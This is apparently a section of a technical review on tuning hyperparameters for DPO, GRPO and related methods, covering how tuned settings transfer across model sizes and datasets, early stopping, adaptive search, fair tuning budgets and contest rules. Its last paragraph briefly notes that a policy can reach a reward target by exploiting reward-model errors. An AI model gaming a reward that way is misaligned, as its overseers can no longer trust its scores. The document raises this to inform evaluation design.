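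## Whether tuned settings carry over to another model, dataset or test

A researcher can avoid running a sweep by copying settings that someone else has tuned, and many comparisons do this for their baselines. This works only if good settings for one model, dataset and test are also good for another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) checked whether that holds for DPO. They used 11,849 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation.

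### The same nine configurations at five sizes

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, each model trained with DPO for 2,031 steps, one pass through the 259,000 preference pairs in the Dolci dataset. Mahadik and colleagues ran the same core grid of nine configurations on every model, combining learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-6}$ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added one to nine more configurations per model, mostly to cover learning rates that looked promising at that size.

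They scored the models on 11 tests. In the four chat tests, including AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other models, a language model judges the answers. The other seven are static tests with fixed scoring rules, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. To combine tests with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from the average configuration and averaged over a group of tests $G$:

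$$Z_{i,G} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\frac{x_{i,b}-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $x_{i,b}$ is the score of configuration $i$ on test $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that test's scores over the configurations. This gives a chat score, a static score and an overall score that weights all 11 tests equally. The cost of choosing configuration $i$ instead of the best one is its normalised regret:

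$$\text{Regret}_{i,G} = \frac{\max_j Z_{j,G} - Z_{i,G}}{\max_j Z_{j,G} - \min_j Z_{j,G}}$$

The best configuration has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. If the scores were evenly spread, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5. Because regret is a share of the range between the best and worst scores, a regret of 1 can mean a large drop in score for one model and a trivial one for another.

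At 4B, the best and worst configurations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below the SFT model. If 176 points is the gain of the best configuration, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times out of three.

### Chat tests and static tests prefer different learning rates

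The table gives the learning rate of the best configuration for each score. An asterisk marks a rate at the edge of the range tried for that model.

| Model | Chat score | Static score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $8\times10^{-6}$* | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$* | $8\times10^{-6}$* |
| 4B | $4\times10^{-7}$* | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
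| 8B | $4\times10^{-7}$* | $4\times10^{-6}$* | $10^{-6}$ |
| 14B | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$* | $4\times10^{-7}$ |

At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for static tests was ten times the best one for chat. Two groups could therefore tune DPO carefully on the same model and data but recommend very different baseline settings, because one tuned for chat and the other for static tests. Seven of the 15 best rates were at the edge of the range searched, so the true best values may be even further apart.

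Mahadik and colleagues also measured how similarly the tests ranked the configurations, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The average correlation between two chat tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on the model. Between two static tests it ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, which is partly to be expected because these tests measure different abilities. For models of 1.7B parameters or more, changing the judge from a Qwen model to a Gemma model had little effect on the chat rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90, but at 0.6B the correlation was −0.27.

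Rankings can also differ between chat tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 tended to rank the nine configurations in the opposite order to the other three chat tests, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.42. Many published comparisons of DPO, SimPO and their variants rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2.

Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss (the DPO loss on preference pairs held out of training) takes the least compute, but it did about as badly as choosing at random. Average regret was 0.62 on the chat score, 0.50 on the static score and 0.53 overall, and at 0.6B the chosen configuration was the worst for chat. One problem is that β is part of the loss. If two runs with β at 0.01 and 0.04 produced identical models, with a gap of 20 between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, their losses would be 0.60 and 0.37. Even among runs with the same β, the correlation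 between low loss and overall score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five model sizes.

Validation loss is sometimes useful. In a preliminary search with 20 trials per model and different SFT models, the trial with the lowest loss at each size, 4B and 14B, also had the best static score. But the 4B trial ranked only 16th out of 19 for chat.

Another signal that takes little compute to measure is the preference margin, the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that in a sweep of β on Llama-2-7B, the margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic. Choosing the run with the largest margin would tend to select a model that performs poorly on logic.

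### From one model size to another

In the Qwen3 experiments, the best learning rate for the overall score fell by a factor of 20 between 1.7B and 14B. This changed how the nine configurations in the core grid ranked by chat score. Their order was similar at 0.6B and 1.7B (a correlation of 0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82). All six correlations between a small model and a larger one were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that ranked high on the small models tended to rank low on the larger ones.

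Mahadik and colleagues also took the core configuration with the best overall score at one model size and looked up its regret at another. For both small models, the best configuration was a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ and β = 0.01. Its regret was 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8B, so settings did not always transfer better to a model closer in size.

It's hard to see why an 8B model would tolerate a learning rate that a 4B model can't. Each configuration had only one training seed, so luck may account for some of the difference. With nine configurations, a single correlation also has to be beyond about ±0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Some of the regrets are also inconsistent. The study lists the same best core configuration at 8B and 14B, but gives its regret at 4B as 0.028 in one case and 0.251 in the other. The fall in the best learning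 rate is more convincing than any single transfer because it continues over four sizes. In the preliminary search, which used validation loss, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 11 over the same sizes.

Rankings did not reliably carry over between models of similar size from different families. The correlation between the overall rankings was 0.67 for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.67 for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and −0.40 for the two 8B models. *The Viscosity of Logic* likewise reports that the same sweep of β caused abrupt changes in Mistral-7B but smooth trade-offs in a Qwen model. Rankings can reverse between families, but these are too few models to show how often.

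Some settings carry over in supervised fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA learning rate stayed at about $10^{-3}$ for models from 0.6B to 32B parameters in two families. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case. This is compatible with the DPO results because the study used a different training method and measured loss, which was a poor guide to DPO's performance on other tests.

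### From one dataset to another

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the core grid on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, starting from the same SFT models. For each dataset, the table gives the learning rate and β of the core configuration with the best overall score, and the regret from using that configuration on the other dataset.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
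|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine configurations on each dataset was the worst on the other. The best configurations for the two datasets are at opposite corners of the grid, so better values may lie outside it in both directions.

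The length of the runs may explain part of the reversal. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took only 469 steps. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rates for the two datasets allowed almost the same total movement, with AdamW's rough limit on how far a weight can move at about 0.0010 for Dolci and 0.0009 for UltraFeedback. This suggests adjusting a learning rate copied from another dataset for the number of steps, though it doesn't explain why UltraFeedback favoured a higher β. Running the grid on 60,000 Dolci pairs would show how much of the effect comes from the data itself.

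### What a copied baseline can do to a comparison

Suppose a researcher trains the 8B model on Dolci with a new algorithm, tunes that algorithm over the nine core configurations, and takes DPO's settings from a paper that tuned DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO would then run with the worst of the nine configurations. Even if the new algorithm were identical to DPO, it would appear to win by the difference between the best and worst scores in the grid.

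Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO, so extending this conclusion to SimPO, PPO or GRPO is an inference. Two earlier results support it. Dutulescu and colleagues found that published learning rates worked badly for SimPO, and Dokmeci and colleagues found the same for ORPO. Shared settings can cause a similar problem when a study covers several model sizes. If the best learning rate changes with size differently for each algorithm, a fixed rate will favour different algorithms at different sizes. Rankings could then reverse, as Li's did, even if the tuned algorithms kept the same order at every size.

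### Choosing a configuration before training ends

Retuning takes less compute if researchers can drop bad configurations early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the overall ranking of configurations after 600 steps, about 30% of the run, with the final ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63. At 4B, the configuration that led at step 600 also finished first, whereas the best core configuration from the 1.7B model was almost the worst.

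Training nine configurations for 30% of the run and finishing only the leader takes the equivalent of 3.4 full training runs instead of nine, plus the evaluations. When the leader is chosen also matters. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, compared with 0.72 after 30%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the eventual winner took the lead only at step 1,400.

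These figures come from checkpoints of full-length runs. At step 600 the learning rate was still at about 78% of its peak. In separate 600-step runs it would have fallen to zero by then, and the configurations might have ranked differently.

### Search methods that learn from earlier runs

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials. Mahadik and colleagues compared it with four adaptive methods, which use those results to decide what to try next or which runs to stop.

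The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides finished trials into a good group (here the top third) and a poor group. It estimates how densely each group covers the search space, then proposes a configuration from a region where good trials are common relative to poor ones.

Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) predicts a range of likely scores for an untried configuration. The conformal step compares these ranges with actual results and adjusts their width so they contain the intended share of scores. CQR then uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial.

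Successive halving starts many configurations and repeatedly drops the worse half. With comparisons at steps 400, 800 and 1,600, as in this study, 16 starting configurations would need 13,662 training steps, or 6.7 full runs. The asynchronous version, ASHA, doesn't wait for all 16 to reach a comparison point. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) describes ASHA as continuing a run if its score is among the best so far at that point and stopping it otherwise.

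BOHB combines a model that proposes promising configurations with early-stopping rules from Hyperband, a method based on successive halving. In this study, BOHB and ASHA had the same comparison points.

Mahadik and colleagues tested these methods in simulation, without training more models. They fitted four interpolation models to the scores they already had and used them to predict the score for any combination of learning rate and β within the tested range. They ran each search with two simulated workers and repeated it 25 times with different seeds.

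With a budget of about two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the adaptive proposals began. With about 16 full runs, CQR was clearly better than random search under all four interpolation models, by 0.08 to 0.16 on the standardised chat score. TPE and BOHB were clearly better under three, and ASHA under two. The benefit also varied with model size. Under one interpolation model, ASHA gained 0.29 at 14B, while no method gained more than 0.02 at 1.7B. Adaptive search therefore starts to help somewhere between two and 16 full runs. CQR can't help before its sixth trial, because its first five are random. The simulations can't narrow the range further, because each interpolation rests on only 10 to 18 configurations per model.

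### Tuning GRPO on a small proxy model

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tune six GRPO hyperparameters, doing most of the tuning on a model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the same family as the target. Their method, JF-HPO, selects configurations with a Gaussian process, which predicts both a score and its uncertainty. It saves checkpoints so that a promising trial can resume where it stopped, and uses the target model only for full-length training.

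Every search method had 48 hours. The table shows accuracy averaged over two mathematics tests and two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The recipe is the set of hyperparameter values recommended by VeRL, the training library used in the experiments.

| Model | VeRL recipe | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 64.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 79.7 |

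On grade-school mathematics with the Qwen model, the average trial took 8.8 hours with random search, 2.2 with BOHB and 0.59 with JF-HPO, so 48 hours is enough for about 5, 22 and 81 trials respectively. Choosing between BOHB and JF-HPO mattered much less than tuning at all. On Llama, tuning raised GRPO's MATH score from 23.0% at the recommended settings to 48.6%, so an untuned baseline would have understated GRPO's score by 25.6 points.

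Chen, Xiao and colleagues also varied one hyperparameter at a time on the 0.5B proxy and found that the learning rate affected accuracy most and the KL coefficient least. The learning rate and the clipping range also transferred less well to the target model than the KL coefficient did. A setting that hardly affects the score will seem to transfer well whatever its value, so the proxy is least reliable for the setting that most needs tuning. In some failed transfers, learning rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ worked on the proxy but made the larger model overfit. Larger Qwen3 models trained with DPO also tended to need lower learning rates.

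Across five random configurations, the proxy's ranking had a reported rank correlation of 0.90 with the 7B model's, which means the two rankings differed only by swapping one neighbouring pair. Two unrelated rankings of five would agree at least that well about 4% of the time. The result is encouraging evidence that the proxy ranks configurations correctly, but five configurations is a very small sample.

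### Tuning on the last block of the same model

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, tune the learning rate on the same model they want to train. In their method, TipSweep, they test several learning rates while training only the model's last transformer block (one of the repeated groups of layers that make up most of the network). They then rescale the best rate for training all the blocks.

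If each of $k$ blocks contributes about equally to lowering the loss, one step at learning rate $\eta$ lowers it in proportion to $k\eta$. To keep the effect of a step constant as $k$ changes, the learning rate should scale as $1/k$. This rule holds when the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. If the software updates 16-bit weights directly, rounding discards many small changes, and the share that survives grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$. The effect of a step is then proportional to $k\eta^2$, so the learning rate should scale as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Experiments with SFT, DPO and GRPO roughly followed both rules.

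For one 6.7-billion-parameter model and dataset, TipSweep selected a learning rate of $7.6\times10^{-6}$ with 32-bit weights and $6.1\times10^{-5}$ with 16-bit weights. A learning rate copied without checking the number format could therefore be off by a factor of eight.

TipSweep's search over 20 learning rates, including the final full training run, took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of an ordinary sweep. But TipSweep tunes only the learning rate, and its main savings depend on a fixed dataset, so they don't extend to online algorithms. It also selects by training loss. Validation loss predicted the quality of DPO models poorly, so a rate it selects for DPO still needs checking on the intended tests.

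### Does early stopping penalise slow starters?

Early stopping is fairly safe for comparing configurations of one algorithm that learn at similar speeds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out that successive halving implicitly assumes that the learning curves it discards would not have overtaken the others later. That assumption is riskier when comparing different algorithms. For example, TR-DPO that updates its reference model every 1,024 steps is still identical to DPO at step 600, so a comparison at that point can't detect any benefit from the update.

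Stopping rules based on training behaviour can also favour one algorithm. JF-HPO stops a trial if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence rises by more than 15%, the reward falls by more than 10%, or the reward stays at zero. These rules may suit GRPO with a fixed reference. But resetting the reference returns the KL divergence to zero, and even steady growth from zero exceeds 15% per step at first. An algorithm that resets its reference could trigger the KL rule while training normally.

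Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found real cases of slow starters that finished ahead. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but led to higher final performance. They describe the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$ with the curve

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

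where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. Take two invented algorithms with $R_0 = 0$ and $B = 1$. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and needs 3,000.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
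| Fast algorithm | 25% | 38% | 45% | 47% |
| Slow algorithm | 15% | 30% | 45% | 51% |

Any comparison before 9,000 hours would show the fast algorithm ahead. Choosing it is right if the runs end at 3,000 hours, and a mistake only when the early result is used to predict the result of a longer run.

Khatri and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to the first part of each run and comparing the predicted results. When they fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of stable runs, the predictions closely matched the results at 16,000. This approach needed half of each run, more than the 30% that was often enough to rank DPO configurations. Three repeated runs suggested an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling, so the method can't separate algorithms whose ceilings differ by less than that.

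Extrapolating learning curves may be less reliable in other settings. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) studied how classifiers for tabular data improve with more training examples. About 14% of the learning curves had significant irregularities, such as getting worse with more data, and these were harder to fit. Crossing curves also made it harder for successive halving to find the best classifier. The paper notes that choosing a method by its fitted curve often works no better than choosing whichever method is ahead at the last measurement.

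## How to give algorithms a fair tuning budget

In Mahadik and colleagues' grid, the best DPO settings on one dataset could be the worst on another, so a fair comparison usually requires tuning each algorithm on the specific model and dataset. The researcher then has to decide which resource to divide equally among the algorithms.

### What to hold equal

The simplest choice is to give each algorithm the same number of trials. This favours algorithms with few hyperparameters that matter, because the same number of trials covers their search space more thoroughly. It also favours algorithms whose runs use more compute, since every trial counts the same. Equal compute favours algorithms with short runs. Equal coverage, which means trying the same number of values for every hyperparameter that matters, gives far more trials to the algorithm with more of them.

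Suppose a DPO run takes 2 GPU-hours and a PPO run takes 10, and that two hyperparameters matter for DPO and four for PPO.

| Held equal | DPO trials | PPO trials | DPO GPU-hours | PPO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 27 | 27 | 54 | 270 |
| Compute | 81 | 16 | 162 | 160 |
| Coverage, three values each | 9 | 81 | 18 | 810 |

Each row is fair by its own standard, but the number of PPO trials ranges from one fifth to nine times the number of DPO trials.

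*Show Your Work* compares two sentence sentiment classifiers. Logistic regression did better on average with fewer than 10 hyperparameter trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with more. But each logistic regression run took 1.6 seconds on a CPU, while each network run took 39 seconds on a GPU, so 10 trials of the network take as long as about 240 of logistic regression.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Years of use have narrowed the sensible ranges for popular algorithms, and nobody knows how many tuning trials that experience replaces. The inventors of a new algorithm also have an advantage, because they know its good ranges from development runs that they rarely include in the reported budget. Starting every algorithm from its recommended hyperparameters helps those whose recommendations came from a similar model and dataset, but can ruin the results of others, as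 ORPO's recommended learning rate did in Dokmeci and colleagues' experiment.

A practitioner with a fixed amount of money should care most about comparisons that give each algorithm the same amount of compute for tuning. For a general comparison, giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable default, as long as the researcher also reports how much compute each trial used. Readers can then convert between the two budgets if the report also shows how the result changes with the number of trials.

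### The expected best of k trials

*Show Your Work* gives a formula for that curve, and it needs no extra training runs. Take the $n$ scores from a random search and sort them from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(n)}$. If someone draws $k$ of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that none is above $v_{(j)}$ is $(j/n)^k$. The chance that $v_{(j)}$ is the best of the $k$ is the difference between two such terms, so the expected best score is

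$$\hat E_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{j-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

In the earlier example with five learning rates, A's sorted scores are 40, 50, 52, 55 and 70. For two trials, their weights are 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%, so the weighted average is 58.6.

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| B | 60.8 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 |

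B leads after two trials, they tie after four, and A leads after five. If the researcher never tries the same rate twice, A is already slightly ahead after three trials, by 63.7 to 63.5. This second calculation is the right one if these five rates are the whole search space and nobody would repeat a run.

In a real search, the $n$ runs are usually a sample from a continuous range. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves that the formula then gives an answer that is too low on average, because it can draw the same run twice. The unbiased alternative averages the best score over every set of $k$ different runs, which for A and B gives the same figures as sampling without repeats. In one simulation with 25 runs, the original formula on average ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

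Removing the bias makes the estimate depend more on the highest score in the search, which may come from a lucky run. When $k$ equals $n$, the unbiased estimate is that score alone. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The choice matters little when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. With 30 runs and $k = 5$, the original formula gives the top score a weight of 16% and the unbiased one 17%. At $k = 30$, the weights are 64% and 100%. Researchers should therefore trust the left part of the curve, where $k$ is small, more than the right.

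Error bars on the right part of the curve are also unreliable. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* tested the usual method, which resamples the observed runs. With 50 runs, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $k = 20$. Both formulas treat the observed scores as true scores, so selection bias raises the curve as $k$ grows.

The number of trials a random search needs depends on how good the configuration has to be. The chance that at least one of $k$ random trials falls in the best 5% of the search space is $1 - 0.95^k$. This chance is 75% with 27 trials and first passes 95% with 59, regardless of the number of hyperparameters.

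The best 5% may not be good enough, though. In the earlier calculation with four hyperparameters that matter, only 1.2% of the space is good, and 59 trials have a 52% chance of finding a good configuration. The calculation also doesn't cover configurations outside the ranges.

### A precedent from image generation

Researchers studying generative adversarial networks (GANs) faced much the same problem. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many versions, each with reported advantages. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven versions the same network design and the same tuning budget. For each version on each of four image datasets, they drew 100 random configurations from wide ranges, then retrained the best one with 50 new seeds.

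No version was best on every dataset. WGAN GP had the best score on photographs of faces but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues also estimated the best score at each budget and found that a worse algorithm with a large budget can beat a better one with a small budget. They conclude that most versions can reach similar scores with enough tuning. That is a fair summary across datasets, but the gaps on single datasets were large. On faces, WGAN GP scored 30 and the weakest version scored 66, where lower scores are better.

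Several of their choices are relevant to RLHF. They tuned each version instead of relying on its authors' suggested settings, because those often did much worse. They accepted that versions with fewer hyperparameters have an advantage when each version gets the same number of trials, reasoning that practitioners face the same advantage. They also retrained the best configurations. On one dataset, the best configuration of a version called LSGAN had an average score of 87 and a standard deviation of 48 when retrained, so its result in the original search was a poor guide to what a user could expect.

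The whole study took about 6.85 GPU-years, or 60,000 GPU-hours, for networks that are tiny by the standards of language models.

### When two honest searches support opposite conclusions

Two groups can give A and B equal budgets and still reach opposite conclusions, as the sweeps of three learning rates showed. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a procedure as deceptive if, within a given time limit, one permitted search could lead a researcher to conclude that A beats B and another could lead them to conclude that it doesn't.

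Their main example closely resembles Choi and colleagues' image-classifier experiment. SGD, which is plain gradient descent, beat Adam when Adam's ε stayed at its default, but the two did about equally well when the search included ε. Significance tests did not reveal that the result depended on the search, because each search gave clear results for the configurations it covered.

Cooper and colleagues look for a safe procedure by imagining a demon who wants to mislead the researcher. The demon can choose any permitted search, repeat it, and discard results it doesn't like, but it can't rig the random numbers. An honest researcher could get equally misleading results from an unlucky choice of search ranges.

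Their defence is to run one large random search, split it into $R$ groups of $K$ runs, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. If each group has a chance $Q$ of supporting the demon's preferred conclusion, all of them do so with probability $Q^R$. With $Q = 0.5$ and 17 groups, the demon would have to repeat the whole experiment about 131,000 times on average to get that conclusion. The demon can easily produce a conclusion only if $Q$ is close to 1, and if the permitted searches resemble each other, $Q$ can't be close to 1 for both a conclusion and its opposite.

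A number γ measures that resemblance. One permitted search can make any set of configurations at most $e^\gamma$ times as likely as another search does. At γ = 0.1 that factor is 1.11, and at γ = 0.5 it is 1.65. The theorem guarantees that a demon with time for $t$ runs cannot produce both conclusions if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

As an example, suppose each group has 10 runs, covering five configurations of A and five of B, and the demon is limited to 1,000 runs. At γ = 0.1, the formula gives $\sqrt{1000 \times 2.72/10}$, which rounds up to 17 groups. At γ = 0.5, it gives 122 groups.

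| | Groups | Runs | TPU-hours at the rate of Spangher and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 17 | 170 | 1,500 |
| γ = 0.5 | 122 | 1,220 | 10,500 |

A well-funded group could do 170 runs on a small model. The 1,220 runs would take about a third of the compute that Spangher and colleagues used for their entire benchmark. They would also achieve nothing, because a demon limited to 1,000 runs couldn't finish even one experiment of that size.

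The formula asks for more than the proof needs. An earlier step in the proof shows that the guarantee holds whenever

$$\left(\frac{KR}{t}\right)^{1/R} > \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma K}}$$

Solving this numerically gives 9 groups (90 runs) at γ = 0.1 and 65 groups (650 runs) at γ = 0.5. That makes the stricter case possible, though it still takes a great deal of compute.

In RLHF, this method has two problems besides the compute it requires. Suppose A is better and wins 90% of comparisons between five random configurations of each algorithm. All 17 groups would agree only 17% of the time, so the researcher would usually reach no conclusion. The theorem also assumes that all permitted searches cover the same configurations, but disagreements about RLHF baselines are very often about which ranges to search. If one researcher's range includes a learning rate that another's leaves out, γ is infinite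 and the guarantee no longer holds.

In their own test, Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule that the theorem doesn't cover. They ran 200 configurations each of SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam. They then drew 11 results and took a majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. They accepted a conclusion only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed.

| Claim | Verdicts for | Verdicts against | Conclusion if 75% must agree | If 80% must agree | If 90% must agree |
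|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD beats Adam | 21% | 79% | It doesn't | None | None |
| Momentum beats Adam | 17% | 83% | It doesn't | It doesn't | None |

The rule avoids the original mistake, but the verdicts still depend on the ranges searched. Cooper and colleagues had first narrowed Adam's range to a region where it worked well, and its published runs cluster between 91% and 92% accuracy. They varied momentum's learning rate from almost 0 to 1, and dozens of those runs ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Some of the verdicts against momentum may therefore reflect its wider range.

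Their practical advice, which is easier to adopt than the theorem, is to state how the hyperparameter ranges were chosen and to widen each one until it includes values at which performance starts to fall. Patterson and colleagues similarly recommend plotting performance over a wide range of values for each hyperparameter.

### Reporting sensitivity as a result

If the winner depends on tuning, the amount of dependence is worth reporting as a finding. One option is the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues, with each combination of base model and dataset as an environment. If $\Gamma(e,c)$ is the score of configuration $c$ in environment $e$, rescaled so that environments are comparable, then

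$$\text{sensitivity} = \underset{e}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max_c \Gamma(e,c) \;-\; \max_c\,\underset{e}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\Gamma(e,c)$$

Plotting an algorithm's sensitivity to hyperparameters against its tuned score shows whether a change to the algorithm is worth the extra tuning. Among the versions of PPO tested, rescaling the advantages within each minibatch raised the tuned score more than it raised sensitivity. Two versions that rescaled advantages by the spread of recent returns raised sensitivity more than they raised the tuned score.

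Adkins and colleagues also count how many hyperparameters need separate tuning for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the others fixed at the best shared values. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one has a single hyperparameter that is hard to tune and the other has many. For some versions of PPO, the score levelled off once three hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each additional one.

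A benchmark like that of Spangher and colleagues, who ran most of the same configurations on three tasks, has enough data for a rough estimate of sensitivity, but noise inflates the estimate. If 27 configurations were equally good on all three tasks and each win rate had 3.5 points of independent noise, the average of the highest scores on each task would be about 7 points too high, and the highest three-task average would be about 4 points too high. An algorithm with no sensitivity would therefore appear to have 3 points of it. Adkins and colleagues ran every configuration 200 times, which isn't feasible with a language model. They also warn that a researcher could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments.

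### Contests with a fixed tuning budget

The rules of AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, specify the tuning budget. The winner is the algorithm that reaches set targets fastest on fixed hardware, on tasks that include image classification, speech recognition and translation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which set out the design, acknowledged that entrants might have to think harder about tuning than inventors of optimisers usually do.

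*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest. In one of its two divisions, each entrant supplied a single search space for all eight tasks. The organisers drew five configurations from it and recorded how long the fastest one took to reach the target. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median time. Entrants in the other division got no outside tuning.

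Making the search space part of the entry is a good way to settle who chooses the ranges. The person who knows the algorithm best chooses them, and the entry does worse if they are too wide for five trials. The winner of this division, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster on average than a tuned baseline. Repeats also mattered, because on one image task only one entry reached the target reliably, while several others reached it in at least one of their five attempts and could have looked successful without repeats.

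Making the comparison fair took a lot of compute. Scoring one entry in this division took an average of 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or about 28,000 GPU-hours.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report a new round with nine tasks and 13 entries. Each entry had to use one configuration throughout. They also ran 100 configurations of four optimisers on every task. In the scores below, 1 means reaching the target exactly when the time budget runs out, and a higher score means reaching it sooner.

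| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters searched | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Best score, tuned for each task | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.40 |
| Best score with one configuration | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Share retained | 61% | 66% | 47% | 42% |
| Difference | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Configurations that failed | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |

Of the four, Muon was best when tuned for each task, and NAdamW when one configuration was used for all tasks. With up to five random trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected score because almost none of its configurations failed. NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more trials.

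The table also shows that which optimizer is least sensitive depends on the formula. NAdamW retains the largest share of its tuned score, but DiLoCo has the smallest difference between its tuned and shared scores, which Adkins and colleagues use after rescaling. AdEMAMix is the most sensitive by one measure and Muon by the other. Reporting both tuned and shared scores avoids having to choose between the measures.

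The second-placed entry in the contest's 2026 round shows that an algorithm's name can be misleading. The entry was called AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrant set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the algorithm was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. Better hyperparameters raised Muon's contest score by 0.109, while a different software framework and a faster implementation together raised it by 0.029.

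An RLHF contest could copy the rules about search spaces, trials and repeats. Speed in reaching a reward target would be a poor way to score it, though, because a policy can get there quickly by exploiting errors in the reward model. The organisers would need a judge that entrants hadn't tuned against, and probably a limit on how far the model's scores on other tests may fall.

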